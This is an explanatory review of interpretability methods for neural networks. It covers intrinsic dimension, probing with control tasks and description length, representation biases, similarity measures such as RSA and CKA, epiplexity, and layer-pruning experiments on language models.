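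*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) found a phase of high intrinsic dimension in five language models on three data sets. Layers in this phase were the first to represent the input's full linguistic structure and the first whose activations were useful for other tasks. Models predicted text better when the phase began in an earlier layer. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) reports that the first of two phases, in which a model composes the meaning of its input, takes up fewer layers as training continues.

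So the most abstract information seems to be at the peak in language models but after the peak in protein models. The two kinds of model were tested differently, which may explain part of this difference. For two related proteins to be nearest neighbours, their ancestry has to outweigh everything else that affects the distance between them. A probe can read a property from one direction among many, so it can succeed in a high-dimensional layer where comparing neighbours would fail. In a preliminary look at the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Valeriani and colleagues found three peaks. Neighbouring sentences were most likely to share a sentiment, positive or negative, at the first low point between those peaks.

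### Nested sentences

If the peak reflects linguistic processing, harder grammar should raise it. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) filled a template with random nouns and verbs to make four-clause sentences. One version joined the clauses with "and", as in "the surgeon is doubting and Mary is screaming". The other replaced each "and" with "that", which nests each later clause inside the one before it. They ran sets of 10,000 sentences through six language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and applied TwoNN to the activations at the last token.

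In all six models, activations for the nested sentences reached a higher dimension, and the difference usually appeared at or just before the layers where the dimension peaks for ordinary text. Both versions have the same blanks to fill, so the nested sentences don't contain more independent choices. The models apparently represent the same choices in more dimensions when the clauses depend on one another.

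The researchers also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the predicted next token changed. In four of the models, removing layers around the peak especially affected predictions on nested sentences. This is some evidence that the models use the computation in those layers, though removing a whole layer doesn't isolate any particular part of it.

Other contrasts gave less consistent results. People find "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" harder to follow than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The harder kind had a higher dimension in the earlier layers, but in later layers the gap closed, and in four models it reversed. The researchers measured at the end of the sentence, which in the easier kind falls inside a nested clause, so the reversal may come from the choice of token. The dimension was highest for passages of 100 words, and nesting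 had little or no effect in sentences with only two clauses.

### Predicting brain recordings

The middle layers of a language model predict a listener's brain activity better than the last layers do. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, tried to explain this with intrinsic dimension, which they treat as a measure of "feature richness". They used functional MRI scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of spoken stories, and recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people who listened to a 30-minute podcast. For every layer of six language models and three speech models, they fitted a linear map from the activations to the brain signals and tested its predictions.

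They measured each layer's dimension separately, on 10,000 snippets of general text or speech. Layers with more dimensions tended to predict brain activity better. Across all nine models, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.72 for the scans and 0.43 for the electrodes. Within individual models, the correlation for the scans was at least 0.82 in five of the six language models, but only 0.33 in the smallest Pythia model and slightly negative in one speech model. As Pythia-6.9B trained, its dimension and its ability to predict the scans rose together, with a correlation of 0.96.

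To test whether a high dimension causes the better predictions, the researchers gave each word a random vector and passed it through random sine waves. This produced features with a high dimension but nothing learned from language. Raising their dimension above 150 barely improved the correlation between predicted and actual brain scans, which levelled off at about 0.04. Layers of trained models exceeded 0.1 with fewer dimensions. These correlations are low partly because they are averages over the whole surface of the brain, including areas that don't process language.

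Fine-tuning gave mixed evidence. Training a speech model on the scans raised both its dimension and how much information about word meanings a probe could read. Training it to imitate the activations of Llama-3-8B improved its predictions and gave it more information about meaning without raising the dimension. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello conclude that a high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features. That is a reasonable interpretation of trained language models, but a high dimension alone doesn't show that a model's features are rich.

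### Can the dimension rise at all?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rise in the early layers can't be a rise in true intrinsic dimension. Stretching, bending or folding a sheet of paper doesn't turn it into a solid block, and nearly all standard layers have a similar limit. For some constant L, a layer's outputs are at most L times as far apart as its inputs, and Schulte and Rügamer prove that no such function can increase the dimension. The estimates rise anyway, so they can't be tracking the true dimension, even with a steady bias.

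For example, suppose a ribbon is a metre long and a tenth of a millimetre wide, with 1,000 points scattered over it. The typical gap between neighbours is much larger than the width, so TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1. If you stretch the width to a metre, TwoNN gives about 2, although the ribbon had two dimensions all along. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the reverse, in which multiplying one coordinate by a large factor lowers the measured dimension to 1. A rise in the measured dimension can therefore reflect a real change, in which the network enlarges differences that were too small to detect before.

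The proof most undermines measurements of image classifiers, where researchers measure a layer's whole output. In language models they usually measure only the vector at the last position. Attention brings information to that position from the others, so the dimension measured there could rise without contradicting the proof. Schulte and Rügamer argue separately that the exact dimension of a language model's activations is zero, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so the activations are isolated points, and a set of isolated points has dimension zero. This is correct, but it makes the exact dimension zero for every language model, so that can't be the quantity researchers wanted to measure.

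Schulte and Rügamer also examined what drives the estimates in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. In the early layers, the distances to the nearest neighbours and to more distant ones grew by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios between them towards 1 and raises the estimated dimension. An entropy measure closely related to effective rank rose and fell in nearly the same layers as the estimated dimension. They therefore suggest using the pattern across layers as a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions. Ansuini and colleagues had reported that linear measures miss this pattern, but linear measures can disagree widely with one another.

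### One strong direction

Suppose one direction in a layer has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1 each. The table compares three linear measures before and after removing the strong direction. The last column gives the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variance.

| Variances | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Directions for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4 |
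| 100 and ninety-nine 1s | 3.9 | 19.7 | 99 |
| Ninety-nine 1s | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The participation ratio squares the variances, so the strong direction contributes 10,000 of the 10,099 in the denominator and keeps the ratio low despite the many weak directions. Removing the strong direction raises the ratio from 3.9 to 99, even though the activations then vary in one fewer direction. The strong direction might carry something trivial, such as the position in the text, while the weak ones carry everything of interest.

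Something similar may have affected the brain study. For one listener, a layer's participation ratio correlated with how well that layer predicted the scans at 0.82 to 0.94 in the three OPT models, but at −0.05 in Pythia-6.9B. When dimension was measured instead by counting the directions needed for 99% of the variance, the correlation for Pythia was 0.86. A few dominant directions would produce such a gap between the two measures, but the researchers didn't establish the cause.

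Rescaling the directions to have equal variance would make the participation ratio equal to the number of directions, whatever the network had learned.

### Noise, samples and scale

Pure noise gets the highest possible score. If 4,096 units fluctuate independently and by equal amounts, the participation ratio and effective rank are both 4,096, yet the activations carry no information about the input. You would also need a large sample to find this out. With N samples of such noise in D dimensions, the measured participation ratio is roughly

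DN / (D + N)

which is about 800 for 1,000 samples and 2,900 for 10,000. Two groups could study the same layer and report very different numbers just because one of them used more text.

Intrinsic dimension also depends on the scale of distance. Points scattered slightly around a circle look two-dimensional if you compare neighbours closer together than the width of the scatter, and one-dimensional if you compare neighbours further apart. GRIDE, a later version of TwoNN, lets researchers vary the scale by comparing the distances to the kth and 2kth neighbours. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello looked for a range of k over which the estimate was stable, and settled on 16 for Pythia-6.9B and 128 for the smaller Pythia-410M. Halving or doubling k moved the peak by at most four layers in any of the nine models, so the position of a peak is more trustworthy than its height.

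All of these measures depend on the choice of inputs. A language model given only two-digit sums will probably use fewer dimensions than one given a whole library. Valeriani and colleagues warn that differences in brightness or image resolution can change the dimension considerably in layers close to the input or output. They also found that averaging the activations over positions lowers the dimension. A fair comparison of two networks requires the same inputs, the same number of samples and the same way of turning each input into one vector.

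### Does a low dimension mean good organisation?

A low dimension can come from successful abstraction or from lost information, so you have to check what information is left. A layer that outputs the same vector for every input has a dimension of zero. ESM-2's middle layers also have a low dimension, but they keep information about a protein's ancestry while dropping other details.

Intrinsic dimension doesn't detect fracture either. Both of Kumar and colleagues' skull networks compute everything from a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, so the true intrinsic dimension of any layer is at most 2. Linear measures can detect fracture, but fracture may raise the score. For the V-shaped graph, with x spread evenly from −1 to 1, the participation ratio is 1 with one shared piece, |x|, and about 1.5 with separate pieces for the two arms, so the fractured version would look richer.

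Comparing linear and intrinsic dimension may reveal more about how a network organises information than either measure alone. The three independent dials from Shai and colleagues' work take 26 linear dimensions in the joint form and 6 in the factored form. But six numbers determine all the joint probabilities, so the intrinsic dimension is 6 in both forms. A linear dimension far above the intrinsic one might mean that a network represents independent quantities jointly, or that it represents a single quantity along a useful curve, like the helix that GPT-J uses for numbers.

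## Do probes and similarity scores show what a network computes?

A layer's dimension doesn't show what its activations encode. Researchers usually use probes to find that out, and they compute a similarity score to test whether two networks encode the same things. Both methods can give high scores for reasons that have little to do with what a network computes.

### Why a successful probe proves little

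Let X be the input, Y a property someone wants to predict, and h a layer's activations. The network calculates h from X alone, so the **data-processing inequality** applies:

I(h; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. A layer can lose information about Y but can't hold more than the input did. For example, the information that a photograph shows a cat is already in the pixels, and an image classifier can only rearrange or discard it.

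Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer preserves its whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The probe's success may therefore reflect the probe's own learning more than the layer's representation. Whether a probe succeeds matters less than how easily it can extract the information and whether the network uses that information.

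### Giving the probe a meaningless task

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they trained the same kinds of probe on a **control task**, in which every word in the vocabulary has a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. "Cat" might always count as an adverb, for example. Grammar is no help here, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They define

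selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the larger probe could have achieved much of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

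Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The first layer may give higher accuracy because it makes individual words easier to identify.

Other researchers objected to the choice of control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single label in the control task, so the task, unlike real language, is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on the control task, which made it look unselective, although another test in the paper had found it the most selective. The paper attributes the discrepancy to the mistaken assumption that activations can't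 contain information about random labels. Activations do encode which word they came from, and in the control task the word determines the label.

A control therefore needs to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One of the controls shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position, so detecting position gives a probe no advantage over the control. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat it.

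### Measuring the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both how hard a property is to learn from the activations and how accurately a trained probe predicts it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for 100 words, but only Alice knows which words are nouns and which are verbs. If nouns and verbs are equally common and she has no pattern to exploit, she needs 100 bits to tell Bob which are which.

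She can do better by sending the first 10 labels in full, for 10 bits. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to shorten the rest of the message. If the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, a label costs −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and the whole message takes about 24 bits. If the probe needs 50 examples to become that good, the message takes about 58. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first layer makes the property easier to learn. In general,

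code length = bits for the first block, sent in full + bits for each later block, using a probe trained on all the blocks before it

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 in the table gives each word the same vector in every context. Without the activations, the message would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels (%) | Accuracy, random labels (%) | Code length, real labels (kilobits) | Code length, random labels (kilobits) |
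|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe predicted the random labels more accurately than the real ones, but the code for the random labels was much longer. At this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, and code length did so for none. Voita and Titov also used a method that includes the probe's own description in the code length and removes units the probe doesn't need. It left 33 to 75 of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer for the real labels, and 137 to 481 for the random labels.

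They then replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random numbers. In the first layer, accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. That was still much shorter than the 462 kilobits needed for layer 0 alone, because a layer with random weights still mixes in information from neighbouring words, which often helps to identify a part of speech. So a short code can come partly from a network's design, and researchers still need an untrained network for comparison.

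### What a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the idea of easy extraction precise. An intercepted message in code contains an enemy's plans, in the sense that unlimited computing could reveal them, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. The theory therefore fixes a family of readers, such as all linear probes, and defines

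usable information = uncertainty of the best reader without the activations − uncertainty of the best reader with them

Suppose the input is two random bits and the property is whether they differ. An observer who hasn't seen the bits has 1 bit of uncertainty about the property. Seeing both bits removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the input and the property is also 1 bit. But a linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, so the input's usable information for linear probes is zero. If a hidden unit computes whether the bits differ, a linear probe can read the answer from that unit, and the usable information becomes 1 bit.

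The layer has made existing information usable without adding any. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because a good representation only makes information easier to use.

Whether a network can use information depends on what its later layers can extract. A linear probe is a reasonable approximation because the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums, but several layers together can extract much more. A linear probe may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong property, as happened when people looked for black and white pieces in Othello-GPT.

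### From readable to used

Only a causal intervention can show whether a network uses what a probe can read. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains probes on a task that involves tracking whether a count is odd or even. They are right at least 99.97% of the time, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stay at 50%. The property is clearly readable, but these results don't show whether the network uses it. The paper argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs the information either, because another direction may hold a copy. The network would then perform as before, and a newly trained probe would find the property again.

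Strong interventions can mislead in the opposite way. If two mechanisms both contribute to an answer, a large enough change to one can overwhelm the other, and a researcher may conclude that the first produces the answer alone. An intervention also tests only the features researchers choose, usually with a probe or by looking for the directions along which activations vary most.

### Simple features take up more room

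Researchers can check such methods on networks they have trained to compute particular features. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to give two answers about 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The remaining inputs were noise. The network learned to give both answers perfectly on combinations of inputs it hadn't seen.

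In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer they could predict from each answer. The answer for the easy feature accounted for over 50%, and the answer for the hard one for only about 5%. The output step computes both answers the same way, as weighted sums of that layer's activations.

To see how this can happen in a simplified layer, suppose the easy feature moves the activations to +3 or −3 along one direction, and the hard feature moves them to +1 or −1 along another. A later unit can read either feature without error by checking the sign. But the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total variance. Reversing the easy feature's sign also takes a shift of more than 3, compared with more than 1 for the hard feature.

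Interventions on the trained network showed the same pattern. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about either feature on every input without affecting its answer about the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller intervention. The network therefore used both features, despite their unequal size.

Someone who relied on principal component analysis would have missed this, because the network would have seemed to be doing something trivial. In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the activations form two clusters that correspond to the easy feature. With only those two directions, the network still got the easy answer right every time, but it needed at least four to do better than guessing on the hard one.

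Part of the bias arises because networks learn simple features first, and training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. For example, a network can work out whether two bits differ by checking for "either but not both", or by checking for "first only" and "second only" and combining the results. These methods produce different activations, and measuring only the final answer misses the intermediate steps. The gap disappeared after training on the hard feature first and also counting every pattern of its four inputs.

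The bias isn't universal. ResNets, a common type of image classifier, gave more variance to shape than to colour in pictures of single objects, even though they learned colour first. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, some networks ended up giving slightly more variance to the hard feature. Even among equally difficult features, those that occurred in 10% of the examples took up less variance than those that occurred in half of them, and transformers tended to give more variance to features they had to output earlier.

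The bias also affects what new classifiers learn from the activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues also suspect that sparse autoencoders neglect features with little variance, because leaving one out adds little to the reconstruction error, but they didn't test this.

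### Computing on encrypted numbers

*Representation biases* also describes an extreme case, **homomorphic encryption**, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version for adding digits encrypts each digit by adding a secret random digit and keeping only the last digit of the result. With secret digits 6 and 8, the digits 3 and 4 become 9 and 2. A computer without access to the original digits can add 9 and 2 and keep the last digit, 1. To decrypt that result, we subtract 4, the last digit of 6 + 8. This gives −3, which counts as 7 when the digits start again after 9, and 7 is the sum of 3 and 4.

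If the secret digits are new each time, every encrypted digit is equally likely whatever the original was, so a probe that saw only the encrypted digits would do no better than chance, even though the computer is adding correctly. Real encryption schemes can carry out any calculation made of additions and multiplications, and the result of each step, once decrypted, exactly matches that of the ordinary calculation.

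Nobody suggests that trained networks encrypt their activations, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that computing on encrypted data is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason why networks and brains favour more readable formats. But the example shows that a system may be computing something even if no simple probe can find it. As a safeguard, they suggest first listing everything a system does, then checking whether the features found so far account for all of it. This would quickly expose the missing hard feature in the small network, but nobody could complete the list for a language model.

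### Programs compiled into transformers

In these experiments, researchers know which features a network computes but not the steps it takes. With Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, they know the steps too. Tracr compiles a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention and MLPs can do, into the weights of a transformer that runs it, without any training.

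One such program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. In the compiled transformer, an MLP can assign the marks and attention can average them, and each result has its own place in the activations.

This lets researchers check any measure of what is inside a network against a known answer. A probe should find the marks before it finds the average. A measure of amount should give a low figure for this program and a higher one for a program with more variables. Intervening on the marks should change the average by an amount researchers can calculate in advance. Researchers could also test whether a measure of organisation depends on an arbitrary choice of directions by rotating the activations and adjusting the weights to compensate, as Braun and colleagues did.

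Passing such tests is a minimum requirement, since there is little reason to trust a measure on a language model if it gives the wrong result for a two-step program. But a measure could pass and still fail on a network with superposition, because compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones and keep their variables separate.

### Comparing two networks

**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) compares two networks by the distances between their representations of the same inputs. Researchers run the inputs through both networks and measure the distance between each pair within each network. This avoids matching the networks unit by unit, which wouldn't work because unit 5 in one has no particular relation to unit 5 in the other. If the pairwise distances between three sentences are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 in one network and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 in the other, the pairs have the same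 order in both, so a score based on rank correlation is 1.

**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) works directly on the activations. Let X and Y hold the activations of the two networks, with one row per input, after subtracting each unit's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the strong patterns in one network vary together with the strong patterns in the other. Rotating either network's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, changes nothing.

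Both scores give more weight to features with more variance. Take the simplified layer with an easy feature at ±3 and an independent hard feature at ±1, and compare it with two other layers, one that encodes only the easy feature and one that encodes only the hard feature. The CKA is

81 / (√82 × 9) = 0.99 with the easy-only layer

1 / (√82 × 1) = 0.11 with the hard-only layer

Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare trained networks. A network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Judging by the first score, the network that computed both features is practically the same as the one trained only on the easy feature, although the latter can't compute the hard one. Some networks trained on hard features even looked less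 similar to other networks trained on the same task than to networks that computed only easy features.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the **Platonic representation hypothesis**, after Plato's view that what we perceive is a shadow of a deeper reality. Their evidence was that more capable vision models have more similar representations, and that similarity also rises between vision and language models trained separately. If the hypothesis is right, what researchers learn about one model might apply to many others.

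Networks can also become similar because they learn from similar data. Language models train on much of the same text, and photographs and captions reflect what people choose to look at and describe. The networks could therefore be converging on the human record of the world.

The size of the effect also depends on how you measure it. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, report that Gröger and colleagues corrected the similarity scores for network width and for the selection of layers to compare. After these corrections, overall similarity no longer clearly rose with capability, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours still did.

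Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models, from early ones such as GPT-2 to recent Llama and Qwen models. On ordinary web text, the average RSA score was about 0.53 when they counted all pairs of inputs equally, but about 0.10 when they counted only the closest neighbours. The models' representations are similar in placing a recipe far from a legal notice, but much less similar in which of several similar recipes they place closest together.

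To find out what the agreement depends on, Wu and Khosla altered the sentences for one model in each pair. Shuffling the words cut the score from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing cut it only to 0.44, so the agreement depends on more than which words are present. But changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" hardly affected it, even though the sentences describe different events. Changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" cut the score for such sentences from 0.43 to 0.18. This change replaces a word as well as the logic, but Wu and Khosla think the words aren't the whole explanation, because the effect grows in deeper layers.

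The models were somewhat similar even on lists of made-up words, with a score of 0.31. Such lists have no meaning, so some of the similarity must come from something else, such as spelling.

### Similar activations, different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found that language models had more similar activations on problems that few of them solved than on problems that most of them solved. If similar activations implied similar reasoning, we would expect the opposite. The study used 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 14 of them in the main analysis. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Pairs of models also had more similar activations when they gave different answers than when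 they gave the same one.

Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on the easy problems and 0.76 on the hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and other groups have found that networks add in different ways, which is evidence against it.

They also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode a question in similar ways and then reason differently, but the drop doesn't establish that the reasoning differs. Late layers prepare the next token, and models from different families divide text into different tokens, so their late activations could differ even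 if the models followed the same steps. The probe that sets the dividing line may also be weak. When they trained such a probe on one model and applied it to another, it was right 66% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time.

Usama and Chang then removed the directions that predicted correctness. Only 1.5% of answers changed, but this test used the five problems that all 14 models had solved. Under a looser rule that admitted 224 problems, 5.5% changed. They take this as evidence that the models share information they barely use. It's a narrow test of that claim, since a model can answer without representing whether it will be right.

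Their comparison with untrained models is more damaging to the hypothesis. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while the trained models scored 0.612. Random layers tend to keep similar inputs close together, so two untrained networks can look alike just because they process the same text. A high score is therefore evidence that two networks have learned the same thing only if it exceeds the score for untrained networks of the same design.

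### Convergence without richness

Even real convergence wouldn't show that networks encode much. Two identical copies of a network have a similarity of 1, however little they encode. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that different systems may look alike mainly because they share the easiest features, which dominate the variance in all of them. Networks could represent the topic and tone of a text in similar ways and have nothing else in common. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest, more hopefully, that a problem may have only a few efficient solutions, so capable systems end up with the same ones. Current similarity scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

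A low score is just as hard to interpret. Two networks might get one even though they compute the same difficult feature, because they use different intermediate steps, as with the two ways of checking whether bits differ. Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve the problem, because many directions hold only noise. In Lampinen and colleagues' small network, the output depends on at most two directions in the last hidden layer.

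Model stitching is a more direct test. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, usually through a small trained adapter, and check whether the combination still works. Usama and Chang cite experiments in which stitching worked at early or middle layers but failed at late ones. A successful join shows that one network can use what another encodes, but only for the tasks tested. If simple features are enough for those tasks, those features may be all the two networks share.

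## Can a network's complexity be put in one number?

Probes measure one property of a network at a time, and similarity scores compare two networks. A single number for each whole network would make networks easier to compare. One candidate, from information theory, is the length of the network's shortest complete description, with a longer description meaning a more complex network.

### The shortest program

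The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, because you can add a translator whose length doesn't depend on the string. A network's weights are also a string of bits, so they have a Kolmogorov complexity.

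Nobody can write a program that calculates the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. If someone could, you could use it to write a search program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The search program might be only 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that needs a program of more than a million bits. Trying out every short program doesn't work either, because some of them never stop and there is no general way to tell which. You can only find upper limits. The combined length of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is one such limit, because together they describe the string.

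Proving that something is complex is even harder. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal system of mathematics has a limit, and can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models hold terabytes.

Another problem is that Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random strings. Tossing a coin n times can produce 2ⁿ different strings, but there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs at least c bits shorter than the string. The chance that one of them outputs the string is therefore no more than 2⁻ᶜ, which is about one in a million for 20 bits. Nearly every random string has close to the highest possible complexity, so a file of coin tosses scores higher than a novel of the same length. For the same reason, a network with weights set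 by coin tosses would almost certainly score higher than a trained network of the same size if training had left any pattern in the weights.

### Counting only the structure

If someone tosses a coin 500,000 times and writes each result twice, the resulting million-bit string has a complexity of about 500,000 bits, nearly all of it from the randomness of the tosses. **Sophistication** counts only the structure, which here is the rule that each result appears twice. It is the complexity of the simplest set in which the string is a typical member. In this case, that is the set of all million-bit strings made of matching pairs. For ordinary coin tosses, it is the set of all strings of that length, which has a very short description. Effective complexity, which Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in 1996, also tries to separate structure from randomness.

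These measures assume unlimited computing power, which makes some very complicated things look simple. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. A short program containing the rules and the learning procedure could recreate the trained network, given enough time. By these measures, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although Finzi and colleagues point out that its weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

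They therefore define **epiplexity** (from "epistemic complexity") for an observer with a limited amount of computing. Among all programs P that run within the limit, take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to write down the data X using the program's predictions. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random. A good encryption method produces messages with high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because an observer without the key can't find the pattern in time.

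Searching through all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and use the fall in their error. This resembles the message from Alice to Bob that Voita and Titov used to measure probes. Each example costs some number of bits when the network first sees it, and fewer once training is over:

epiplexity ≈ Σᵢ (bits for example i at first sight − bits for example i after training)

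If the first thousand tokens take 10 bits each to encode, the next thousand 7, and all later ones 6, the estimate is the total above the final 6 bits per token, which is 4,000 + 1,000 = 5,000 bits. The estimate is zero for random data, because the bits per token never fall, and small for an alternating pattern, because they fall almost at once. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. It usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the number of bits.

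Some of the clearest results come from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either on or off. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. That gives eight cases, so any rule can be written in eight bits. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so everything counted as noise. Under rule 54, their predictions kept improving, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules take eight bits to write down, but a model with limited computing power has very different amounts to learn from them.

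Among natural data sets, text had the most epiplexity and images the least, with chess games in between. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail.

Models also absorbed more information from chess games when the final position came before the moves than when it came after them. Models trained with the position first were better at judging which side was ahead in a position, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whatever that structure is about, so a high value doesn't guarantee success at any particular task.

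### How many layers can you remove?

A more practical approach is to delete part of a network and see what stops working. A transformer's design makes this possible, because each layer adds its result to the vector that passes through it:

x₍ₗ₊₁₎ = x₍ₗ₎ + f(x₍ₗ₎)

If f adds little, the next layer receives almost the same vector whether or not the layer is there.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted a block of consecutive layers from each of seven language models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. They chose the block whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, which was usually in the later part of the network. They then briefly trained the remaining network on web text to repair the join, a step they call healing.

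On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the shortened models' accuracy stayed nearly level as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop came after the removal of about 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models.

MMLU scores reflected only part of the damage from removing layers. After healing, the error in predicting the next token rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. In Llama-2-70B this gradual rise continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. The prediction error shows that the deleted layers had all contributed something, although MMLU scores alone might suggest that half the network did nothing.

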